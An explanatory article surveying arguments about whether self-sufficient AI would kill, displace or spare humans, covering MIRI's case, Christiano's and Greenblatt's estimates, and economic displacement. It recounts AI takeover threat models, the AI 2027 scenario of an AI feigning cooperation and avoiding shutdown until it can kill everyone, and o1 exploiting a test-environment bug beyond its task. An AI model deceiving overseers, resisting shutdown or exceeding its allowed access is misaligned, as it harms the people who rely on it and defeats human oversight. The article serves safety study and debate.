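# Would machines eliminate humans once robots can sustain themselves? Takeover, displacement and the loss of habitat

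## What a self-sustaining machine population would be

A self-sustaining machine population would be a set of AI systems and supporting robots, mines, factories and power stations that could maintain itself and grow without human work. None exists yet. People mine the ore, make the chips, run the grid and repair the cooling pumps that today's AI systems need. This dependence gives people crude protection, because an AI system that got rid of them would soon stop running. Writers disagree about what would happen to people if the dependence ended, and their answers range from deliberate extermination to a long and comfortable life without work.

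### What machines still need people for

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To keep running, they would need robots to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns using light), and build more power plants and buildings. In the longer term, Cotra adds, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and cope with the heat and pollution from their industry.

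The list gets longer further up the supply chain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates self-sufficient AI with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics. Lee brings up logging, replacing fibre-optic cable on telephone poles, and a mine in Chile where someone has to be on site for the one per cent of the job that a robot can't do. He also brings up unwritten knowledge, such as the settings that particular machines in Taiwanese chip plants require. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years.

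Self-sufficient AI differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the work people can do at a competitive cost, and from superintelligence, which is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A superintelligence could still depend on people to power and repair its data centre. Self-sufficiency requires equipment as well as ability, so people or machines must already have built the robots and put them to work in the mines.

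Engineers measure a machine system's self-sufficiency by its closure, the share of its parts, materials, energy and know-how that it can supply itself. A system with full closure gathers its own ore and sunlight and needs nothing else from outside.

The need for people would probably end gradually. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all the humans left. Today it would fall to nothing. At "adequacy", machines could keep producing on their own, but badly. At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise without people, as in chess, where a human partner only slows a computer down. Machines that had reached adequacy could outlive humanity but would produce much less without it, so people would still have something to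 bargain with. At supremacy, people's labor would no longer give them bargaining power.

### Four outcomes

Discussions of what comes next often run together four outcomes with quite different causes.

Extinction by intent starts with misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Such systems carry out a takeover, gaining effectively all power against the will of the people who made them. Not every takeover ends in extinction, but in this case the systems then kill every human, perhaps because people might otherwise switch them off. Cotra is interested in self-sufficiency because AIs that killed every human before they could sustain themselves would also destroy themselves. But she does not assume people are safe until AIs reach that point. An AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it lacked, and it might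 hold power for some time while people still did its physical work.

Death as a by-product of industry requires no wish to harm anyone. Factories could heat or foul the places where people live, or they could simply outbid people for them. Suppose a farmer can make a living from a hectare as long as the rent stays below $500 a year, and a company running automated data centres can earn $5,000 from the same hectare by covering it with solar panels. The landowner takes the better offer. Nobody in this transaction dislikes the farmer, and if it happens on enough hectares, bread gets dearer for everyone who eats. To lose a place to live in this way, a person needs only to meet a higher bidder. (A person who owns the hectare does rather well out of the deal, which is why so much of the later argument concerns ownership.)

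People could also survive but lose power. Disempowerment, the usual term, means that people lose the ability to steer the economy, the state and their own future, whether or not they survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with sudden takeover. In the gradual case, firms and governments hand over one task after another because machines do them better, and no AI system has to plot anything. The paper separates relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less influence on economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy booms. If it is severe enough, absolute disempowerment kills people as a by-product.

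In the last outcome, survival in comfort, people live on investments or public payments and have more than they have now. They can still be relatively disempowered. They might eat well and travel but have no say in important decisions. The arrangement would seem fine until the payments stopped and they could do nothing about it.

### How the idea developed

The idea that machines' dependence on people could keep people safe is older than the computer. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the English writer Samuel Butler got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his mock-solemn letter *Darwin among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. In it, Butler proposed that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought this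 might be pleasant enough, because people are mostly kind to the animals they depend on, and machines would depend on people to feed them, mend them and above all produce their young. He argued that if mankind died out, the machines would be as badly off as Britain would be without its livestock.

Butler thought, though, that the dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. He expected people to help them do this because it was in people's interest. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He wrote that if this had already become impossible, the servitude had begun.

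After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. Many people have doubted that this is possible. One objection was that the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe the machine von Neumann imagined, afloat in a "sea" of spare parts with a tape of instructions. It picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together as the tape directs. When the new body is finished, the machine copies the tape into it and switches it on. Because the machine first follows the tape as instructions and then simply copies it, the tape never has to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann later proved that self-reproduction is possible in an abstract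 version, a grid of squares in which each square can be in any of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours.

Von Neumann's proof showed that a machine could in principle copy itself, but it assumed a supply of ready-made parts. A real machine would have to mine raw materials and make the parts. NASA took up that problem in 1980. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the leaders of a ten-week summer study on space automation had decided to avoid the subject because it was too controversial. In the third week the agency's administrator, Robert Frosch, insisted on it, and four participants formed a separate team. They proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would dig up soil, refine it and use it to expand itself. An earlier NASA working group had estimated that an ordinary factory of that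 size would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, while a self-copying one would take less than 20. The agency's next leadership chose not to fund the 1980 plan.

The team's most lasting contribution was its analysis of closure, which it divided into matter, energy and information. A system must be able to shape every material it is made of, power the whole process and control it. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent, with the rest coming from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics and ball bearings. Those percentages overstate how close the machines would be to sustaining themselves. The study's own measure of dependence, the Tukey ratio, divides the mass of outside supplies by the mass of everything the system takes in. A factory that made all its own steel and no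 chips would therefore score very well but be unable to reproduce, and chips are the part that matters most for a population of AIs.

Freitas and Gilbreath also give a condition for full closure to be possible. List every part in the factory, then add any new parts in the machines that make those parts, then the parts in the machines that make *those* machines. If each part brings in one or more new ones on average, the list never ends. If it brings in some smaller number *m*, a list that starts with *N* parts grows to

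*N* + *mN* + *m*²*N* + … = *N*/(1 − *m*),

which is twice the original length when *m* is 0.5 and ten times when *m* is 0.9. The industrial economy as a whole must meet the condition, since its machines already make all its other machines. People run that economy, however, and the team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Raw materials showed a similar pattern. A lunar factory could reach 90 per cent closure by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. To supply all 84 elements in the team's model of American industry, it would have to process 2,984 kilograms. A design that used only 18 elements would need 45. The last few per cent of closure therefore require far more soil, but much of that increase depends on the design, so a list of what AI hardware requires today may overstate what a redesigned version would require.

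Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described two futures for people living beside such an economy, with the same robots but different politics. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) forecast that robots would take over nearly all work and that voters would tax the robot companies to pay everyone a pension, with the retirement age falling gradually towards birth. Companies would carry laws protecting humans in their basic programming. In space, beyond the reach of taxes and voters, machines would compete freely, and any that fell behind would probably become raw material for their neighbours. In a later book, which Joy (2000) quotes at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, which died out when better competitors arrived from the north. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter,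 energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". He thought people had some breathing room because governments collect taxes and markets are never completely free.

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar split by looking at wages. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he considered "uploads", minds copied from human brains into computers. Since copying would be fast and cheap, the number of workers would grow rapidly and wages would fall, while total wealth rose. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models the general mechanism. While computers do only the few jobs they are best at, they make human workers more productive and wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, they mainly replace people, and wages can then fall as fast as the price of computers. In a later book, *The Age of Em*, he nonetheless described most humans as living in "a comfortable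 retirement on their em-economy investments" ("ems" are uploads). The economist Bryan Caplan quoted this on Econlib (2016) and complained that it was bizarre to call such a retirement being marginalized.

Later economists have also distinguished wages from welfare. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* discusses wages too low to buy the food, shelter and energy needed to live, but notes that people with other income could still live well. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economic models, conclude that machines able to reproduce would sharply raise growth and shrink the share of income that goes to workers. Wages could still rise or fall, because they would be a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total. The outcome depends partly on how much production relies on natural resources.

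### Four views and the questions that divide them

Current views fall roughly into four groups. The first is that self-sufficient machines would destroy people because people would be an obstacle or a threat and no longer useful. The second is that machines would spare people because keeping a few billion humans alive would take very little of such an economy's resources. The third, which is close to Moravec's marsupial example, is that competition would push people out without anyone intending it. The fourth is that trade, ownership and law would keep people safe, as in the comfortable retirements that Moravec and Hanson described.

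People who hold these views disagree about what machines would want, and also about questions that are easier to investigate. One is how many people the machines would still need, and for how long, since even a few million indispensable workers would have leverage. Another is how fast robots could multiply, which determines whether people would have decades to adapt or only a few years, and how soon industry would start to crowd them. The third view depends heavily on whether people could still afford land, energy and food if machines were bidding for them too. The fourth depends on whether people could keep their rights, including property rights, once no government needed them as workers or soldiers.

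## The view that machines would destroy people they no longer needed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have made the best-known case that self-sufficient machines would kill everyone. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit of which Soares is president. They put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book with a large online supplement that answers objections. It runs roughly as follows:

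1. A powerful AI will have aims that its makers did not intend, and those aims will leave people out.
2. More matter and energy help with almost any aim.
3. People occupy matter and energy that the AI could use, and they could build a second superintelligence to compete with it.
4. Once machines can run their own mines, power stations and factories, the AI loses nothing it values by removing people.

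On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs care nothing for people and put the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In this view, fear of a rival AI would also give machines a motive to kill people deliberately, while their pursuit of resources might kill people either deliberately or as a by-product of industry.

### Aims that leave people out

*The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its position, argues that the trouble begins with how developers make AI. Engineers write the learning algorithm but not the aims of the system it produces. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same rewarded behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but gave them a liking for sugar and fat. That liking was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI trained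 to be helpful might pursue something that coincided with helpfulness during training but no longer does once the AI has more options.

When MIRI writes that an AI "wants" something, it means only that the system keeps steering towards a particular outcome despite obstacles. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it changes its plans to get round every obstacle and never goes easy on an opponent. An AI that could manage a long engineering project would need the same persistence. It would then treat being switched off or retrained as another obstacle, because either would stop it from reaching the outcome.

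*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that even small differences between an AI's preferences and people's would be enough to make it prefer a world without people. The rest of the case depends on this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that really cared about people in the right way would not kill them. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, and the reviewer thought it depended on how hard it is to give an AI the intended aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in. Much of their confidence comes from their view that nobody knows how to instil aims reliably.

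### What people have that an AI could use

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even an AI completely indifferent to people would have a reason to harm them, because living things store energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the living world releases about ten times the energy that a square metre receives from sunlight in a day.

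If he is right, the whole biosphere holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunshine, and it can be collected only once. But Soares's argument does not depend on the amount being large. An indifferent AI would collect energy from any source that yielded more than it took to collect, and it would not have to choose between the forests, the asteroids and the Sun. Taking the Sun's energy would be enough to kill everyone, because if the AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light, the Earth would freeze even if no machines landed on it.

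In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that both species of chimpanzee are endangered although many people care about them and try to protect them. People keep clearing forest for timber and land, even though they have plenty of both elsewhere. Some chimpanzees survive, though, and so do some horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived. Soares says the horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. The analogies therefore support a prediction of extermination only if no powerful AI is fond of people the way some people are fond of horses.

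Industry on Earth could become lethal well before anyone finished a Dyson sphere. MIRI warns that waste products and heat from machines that copied themselves exponentially could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told Soares in a comment under the post that he too found a wrecked climate a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere.

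### The threat of a second superintelligence

An AI with all the energy it could use might still have a reason to kill people. Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a match for the first even if they were not. The AI could watch everybody and stop any attempt, but people would work hard to evade the surveillance, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier.

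Christiano accepts this reasoning for a weak AI but not for a strong one. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could cut the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter under the same post suggested assigning several superintelligent police to each human. They would use little energy compared with the human's body and could also help run the place where the human lived.

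If Christiano is right, the dangerous period would be when an AI could just about run its own industry but was not yet secure. A weaker AI would have the most to fear from a rival, but it would still need people to keep the power on, so killing them would be suicidal. Once an AI was strong and had its own robots, it could do without people, but it would have little to fear from them and so less motive to kill them.

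A contest among AIs could prolong that period. Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI society as a whole would lose almost nothing by taking a few days longer to expand, but an AI at war with an equally powerful rival could lose a large share of everything by being a few days late. It might then seize what people had, or build without regard for the climate. Soares expects such fights to be short, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead.

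### The sunlight calculation

Some self-described effective accelerationists, or "e/accs", who want AI developed as fast as possible, argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky responds by working out what an AI would give up by sparing the planet.

Suppose the AI has built a Dyson sphere and must leave a gap for the light that would have reached Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of about 6,400 kilometres at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres. At that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², so the Earth's share is

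π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. It comes to $77. Arnault could hand that over without noticing, and he still won't send $77 to anyone who asks.

The comparison refutes the accelerationists' argument, because a low price does not give anyone a reason to buy. An AI that left the gap would have slightly less energy for everything else it was doing, however big the solar system is. Yudkowsky also points out that if an AI did care about people, the solar system would not need to be big. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. On Arnault's scale, the price would fall from $77 to less than a twentieth of a cent, but he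 would still have no reason to pay it if he did not want what it bought.

Random generosity would not help much either. Arnault could give away $77 only about 2.2 billion times before he ran out of money, and he could spend it on far more than 2.2 billion things. Yudkowsky also does not think people could buy the sunlight, because they would have nothing to sell that the AI could not get more cheaply elsewhere.

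But the calculation gives no evidence that an AI would not want to give up the resources. Arnault can buy a $77 biscuit whenever he likes. Yudkowsky says explicitly that whether he does so depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his $170 billion. The calculation removes one reason for feeling safe, but the case that an AI would be indifferent has to come from the argument about training.

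Soares made a similar concession about his own post when Christiano and others objected that an AI might care about people slightly. He replied that he had only explained why an indifferent AI would kill people, and that he would need a separate argument to show that an AI would be indifferent. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right aims.

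### Waiting for the robots

*AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes how an AI might behave while it still needed people. Its two endings diverge in October 2027, when an American company called OpenBrain has evidence that its most advanced AI is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the AI because a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

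This AI aims, roughly, to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It cares about humanity's preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences. It designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve it. The AI Futures Project writes that Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup by the end of 2027, but that people could probably still "pull the plug". Agent-5 therefore gives excellent advice, does favours for politicians and lets officials come to depend on it.

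In *AI 2027*, the United States then has the AI direct a rapid build-up of industry and robots. By 2029, people know they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy, while everyone else works only for show or lives on a very generous basic income. People also know the AIs could overpower them, but they grow more trusting with each week that passes without treachery. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everybody and carries on industrialising.

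For a year or more, then, the world in this story looks just like the comfortable retirement that Moravec and Hanson described. People could not judge which future they were in by how well the machines treated them, because an AI that needed people would treat them well whatever it planned to do later. This makes it hard to learn from experience whether self-sufficient machines are safe.

The killing is harder to explain. People in 2029 can hardly resist, so the AI would have little reason to fear them, though they might conceivably still build a rival. The remaining explanation is that people use land and energy, and the AI does not care about them. The AI Futures Project calls its account of the AI's aims a best guess and says it is very uncertain what aims such systems would have. In the other ending, OpenBrain goes back to AI that people can monitor, and humanity survives under the rule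 of a small committee.

The scenario's dates were earlier than most of its authors expected. At publication, their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By November they expected faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

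Their main evidence was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to, a speed-up that comes five months later in the scenario. Their new dates are for research and office work. The researchers do not estimate when machines could run a quartz mine or a chip plant. If the forecasts are right, very capable AI could exist within about a year and still depend on people for an unknown length of time.

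### An AI that is content with little

The argument assumes that an AI would keep wanting more. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument requires at least one superintelligence to seek all the sunlight, when all of them might instead take a few gigawatts and stop. Many people similarly stop working once they have enough money, and people who can breathe freely don't hoard oxygen.

Some AI preferences might be just as easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to award it a high score. Its developers could award the score. The essay recommends satisfying such preferences in many cases, because refusing would needlessly make an enemy of a system that might have cooperated. It also concedes that this is not a lasting solution once such AIs are vastly more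 powerful than humanity.

Yudkowsky first replies that companies would not settle for an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would carry on. Customers want AI that cures cancer, and Yudkowsky doubts that an easygoing system could do it.

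Yudkowsky's example is o1, then OpenAI's latest model. Testers gave it a hacking exercise that required it to break into a computer and read a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The target computer failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model scanned the network, found that a second mistake let it control the machine running the test, and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the flag. OpenAI had trained o1 to answer hard questions by noticing its errors and trying other approaches. Yudkowsky argues that this persistence comes with the ability to solve hard problems, and that training on harder problems will make models more persistent.

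The example is good evidence that the model would persist at a task, but poor evidence that it would seek more once the task was done. It went to great lengths to get one flag, and nothing in the episode suggests that it would have pursued a second.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that contented people may only look contented. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they observe that many apparently lazy people grab all the resources they can in a board game, and that most of them have never had an easy way to make a billion dollars. They add that an AI with many aims needs only one insatiable aim to keep wanting more. If it had a hundred aims, and one nuclear power station completely satisfied ninety-nine of them, it would still want more energy as long as the hundredth always benefited a little from it. Even a modest aim may have no natural stopping point. They suggest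 in the supplement that an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could go on checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might paint it blue.

The arithmetic correctly implies that an AI would take more resources if nothing else mattered to it, however little it cared about the extra. But if the AI also had a slight liking for people, that might outweigh the extra, which is why so much of the dispute is about whether it would have one.

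An AI that is easily satisfied might also build one that is not. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who hates work and sees an easy way to create a tireless servant, so creating it is the lazy thing to do. The same could happen with a "satisficer", an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough. If it needs a 99 per cent chance of finishing a task, it can do the work itself or build a second AI that pushes the chance as high as possible. Both plans are good enough, and the second may take less effort, but it would leave an AI that is never satisfied loose in the world.

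This shows that laziness would not prevent an AI from building such a successor, but not that a lazy AI would build one. By Soares's own reasoning, a new superintelligence with different aims is the most dangerous thing anyone could build, for the lazy AI as well as for people. The lazy AI would have to give its successor aims it could accept, a problem its own makers failed to solve. (In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI has to solve the same problem before it can safely design Agent-5.) An AI that already had everything it wanted might reasonably decide not to take the risk.

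Yudkowsky and Soares say the lazy servant-owner is a simplification of their real reason, which they give in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. They think a mind that pushes the world towards some outcome has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, stops at the right point and avoids building anything that would push harder. If developers trained an AI to be lazy, they predict, the laziness would be superficial and would disappear before the AI was capable enough to cure cancer. They base this on a lesson they draw from past research on the problem. Nobody has tested it on a system that is anywhere near that capable and was trained to want little.

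They argue that even an AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems would start with this one, because its factories would be on Earth and the easiest material to dig up would be under people's feet. To be harmless, an AI would have to be content with very little, and early on. Having most AIs like that would not help much if one was different, and Yudkowsky thinks the only way to avoid building that one is an international treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere. However, that AI would have to get past the contented AIs already there, which would have their own small holdings to protect.

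## The view that machines would spare people because it costs so little

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees with Soares that an AI with all the power and no interest in people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of its industry. But he thinks an AI could be misaligned enough to seize power and still care slightly about people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that a takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction and would kill, on average, about half of the people alive at the time. Paul Christiano took a similar view in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, putting the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50 per cent.

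Greenblatt and Christiano both argue from how few resources an AI would need to keep people alive. Yudkowsky's sunlight calculation also put the amount very low, but this did not reassure him, because he thought an AI that wanted nothing from people would not give up even that much. Greenblatt and Christiano reply that almost any preference for human survival, however weak, would be enough for an AI to give it up.

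### The price of keeping people alive

An AI that spared people would mainly lose time. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so to keep people alive the AI would have to build a little more slowly or house them somewhere safe first. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano also guesses "more like a month than a year". The delay would be shorter if AI developed faster. Christiano says it would be hours or days on MIRI's view of how abruptly AI will advance, which he finds implausible.

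A delay uses up resources because the universe is expanding. Galaxies keep passing out of reach, so a civilisation that sets out later can get to fewer of them. For a rough check, suppose that everything now within reach would slip away at a steady rate over ten billion years. That is 120 billion months, so a delay of one month would lose

1 / 120,000,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

of the total, and a delay of a year would lose one part in ten billion. This fits Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth, and Christiano's of somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth.

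How well people lived would depend on how much of its resources the AI was willing to use for them. Keeping the Earth's environment intact would use the most, though Greenblatt thinks even that would probably take less than a billionth. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would use less. Scanning people's brains and running them as uploads would use the least, perhaps a trillionth. Greenblatt counts an upload as survival only if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. An AI with only a very weak preference for sparing people might well choose one of the options that use less, so some of the futures in which machines spare humanity would still be dreadful.

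Christiano compares the small share of resources needed to spare humanity with what people already spend on things that matter little to them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. The example of Bernard Arnault refusing to part with $77 involves one man and one request, whereas Christiano's comparison draws on the varied wants of a whole species. Which is the better guide depends on whether training gives an AI a few tidy aims or many untidy ones, and Christiano expects untidy ones.

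If an AI has so few resources to gain or lose by sparing people, a slight dislike of them could determine its choice as easily as a slight liking. Christiano makes this point himself, and he criticises Soares for concentrating on resources when small preferences in either direction would outweigh them.

### Where a weak preference might come from

An AI might pick up some concern for people in training. Christiano thinks there are many ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it and that it has dealt with. He could see the chance of this being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent. Another commenter under Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would respect the boundaries of any people it found, though it would have no wish to create people if there were none.

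Training can affect behavior well beyond the situations it covers. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models then behaved better in other domains too, and the improvement persisted when testers put them under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging, but people were still running those models and could retrain them, so the test provides little evidence about whether such traits would last in an AI that no one controlled.

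Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build that thing rather than keep existing humans. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but, given enough power, might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes similarly expected that if some concern for people did get into an AI's aims, the usual result would be crude simulated humans praising the AI around the clock.

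The same reader saw only a 1 per cent chance that training would lead an AI to spare people after taking over. The reader argued that developers skilled enough to give an AI a lasting concern for real humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a good objection if concern for people is hard to instil and developers either succeed fully or fail completely. It is weaker if Christiano is right that a little concern is common, because an AI could then have some concern for people and still take over for the sake of goals that mattered more to it.

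Trade is the other possible reason to spare people. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who wanted humanity to survive and would pay for it, and Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states to sell to them. Some philosophers think an AI might spare people as its side of a bargain with civilisations it could never contact, which they call acausal trade. Greenblatt points out that only a few aliens would need to be willing to pay. The sceptical reader gave this route a 5 to 10 per cent chance, because the aliens would have to care about these particular humans rather than settle for a trillion other happy beings elsewhere.

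### When weak kindness is not enough

The calculation about galaxies assumes a patient AI. Suppose instead that an AI valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait. A month's delay would cost it

1 − 0.9^(1/12) ≈ 0.9 per cent

of everything it hoped to gain, about a billion times what the patient AI would lose. A very weak preference for human survival would not cover that. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would get less out of a prize that took years to win, and it would be more willing to accept a deal with people in the meantime.

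Competition could also make sparing people a greater sacrifice, because even a few days' delay could badly hurt an AI in the kind of war between AIs that Christiano described. Several AIs might slightly prefer to keep people alive, but each could find that acting on this preference alone would ruin its position. They could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together. However, one commenter under Soares's post pointed out that AIs might agree to divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. An agreement would protect people only if at least one AI thought human survival was worth bringing up. Another commenter recalled that colonial powers constantly fought one another and still subdued the people whose land they took.

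An AI might also mildly prefer that people live but never act on that preference. Human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main business, even when this would take few resources, because somebody still has to notice the problem and arrange a solution. A road builder may prefer not to kill hedgehogs but never send anyone to look for them. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely, partly because AIs carrying out an enormous industrial expansion might be better than people at handling small tasks along the way.

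Even if none of this went wrong, a weak preference for sparing people would mainly protect them from industry. It would do little to restrain an AI that needed to kill people to win power, or one that had a stronger reason to kill them.

### How Greenblatt reaches 25 and 50 per cent

Greenblatt estimates the deaths from each of these causes separately, assuming that a takeover happens. He excludes cases in which AIs gain power by paying people and largely keeping their side of the deal.

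He starts with industrial growth. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a weak motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that impatience, competition or neglect makes a weak motive insufficient. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares much more than that, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources. Stronger concern would overcome many of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15, which raises the result to 72 per cent. Some AIs might not want rapid growth at all, and that helps a little more. He ends up with about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. On average about 30 per cent of people die from this cause: 15 points come from extinction,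 7 from cases where a large share but not everyone dies, and another 7 or so from milder cases.

Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to want to kill people. He says it might develop an odd preference about them because they feature so prominently in its training. For example, it might want to rewire everyone's brain to approve of it, which he counts as death if done without consent. But he expects an AI that reflected on its aims to settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. He puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8 per cent, and of extinction at 4 per cent.

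The takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most of humanity. A weaker AI is more dangerous because it may be unable to be sure of winning without killing large numbers of people. Failed attempts could also be deadly, for example if one of many rogue AIs started a pandemic. But an AI might want human allies for a while. Provided industry does not wipe everyone out, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover would kill 25 per cent of people on average and have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

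If the three causes are independent, the chance that humanity escapes extinction is

0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78,

which leaves a 22 per cent chance of extinction. Greenblatt's figure is "~25%". In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of humanity killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The 35 per cent follows roughly from his other numbers. When humanity survives, industry kills about 16 per cent of people on average (14 points divided by 0.85, the share of cases without extinction), and the takeover kills about 21 per cent. If a wish to kill accounts for another 3 per cent, each person's chance of surviving all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64 per cent, which leaves about a 36 per cent chance of death.

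Every probability in this calculation is a guess. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. The estimate of how much a delay would lose is based partly on physics, but the length of the delay is a guess too. Greenblatt has also revised his estimate of the chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, from 50 per cent in a comment under Soares's post to perhaps 20 per cent later.

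The result depends mostly on the 85 per cent chance that an AI would care even a little. The sceptical reader put that chance at 10 to 15 per cent at most. Replacing 85 with 12.5 per cent, and leaving the rest of the first step unchanged, lowers the chance that a weak motive exists and is enough from 68 per cent to 10. Industry would then kill most people in about nine takeovers out of ten, and the other two causes would hardly affect the total. Greenblatt and the reader agree about how much an AI would give up by sparing people, and almost all of the gap between their estimates comes from how likely they think an AI is to care.

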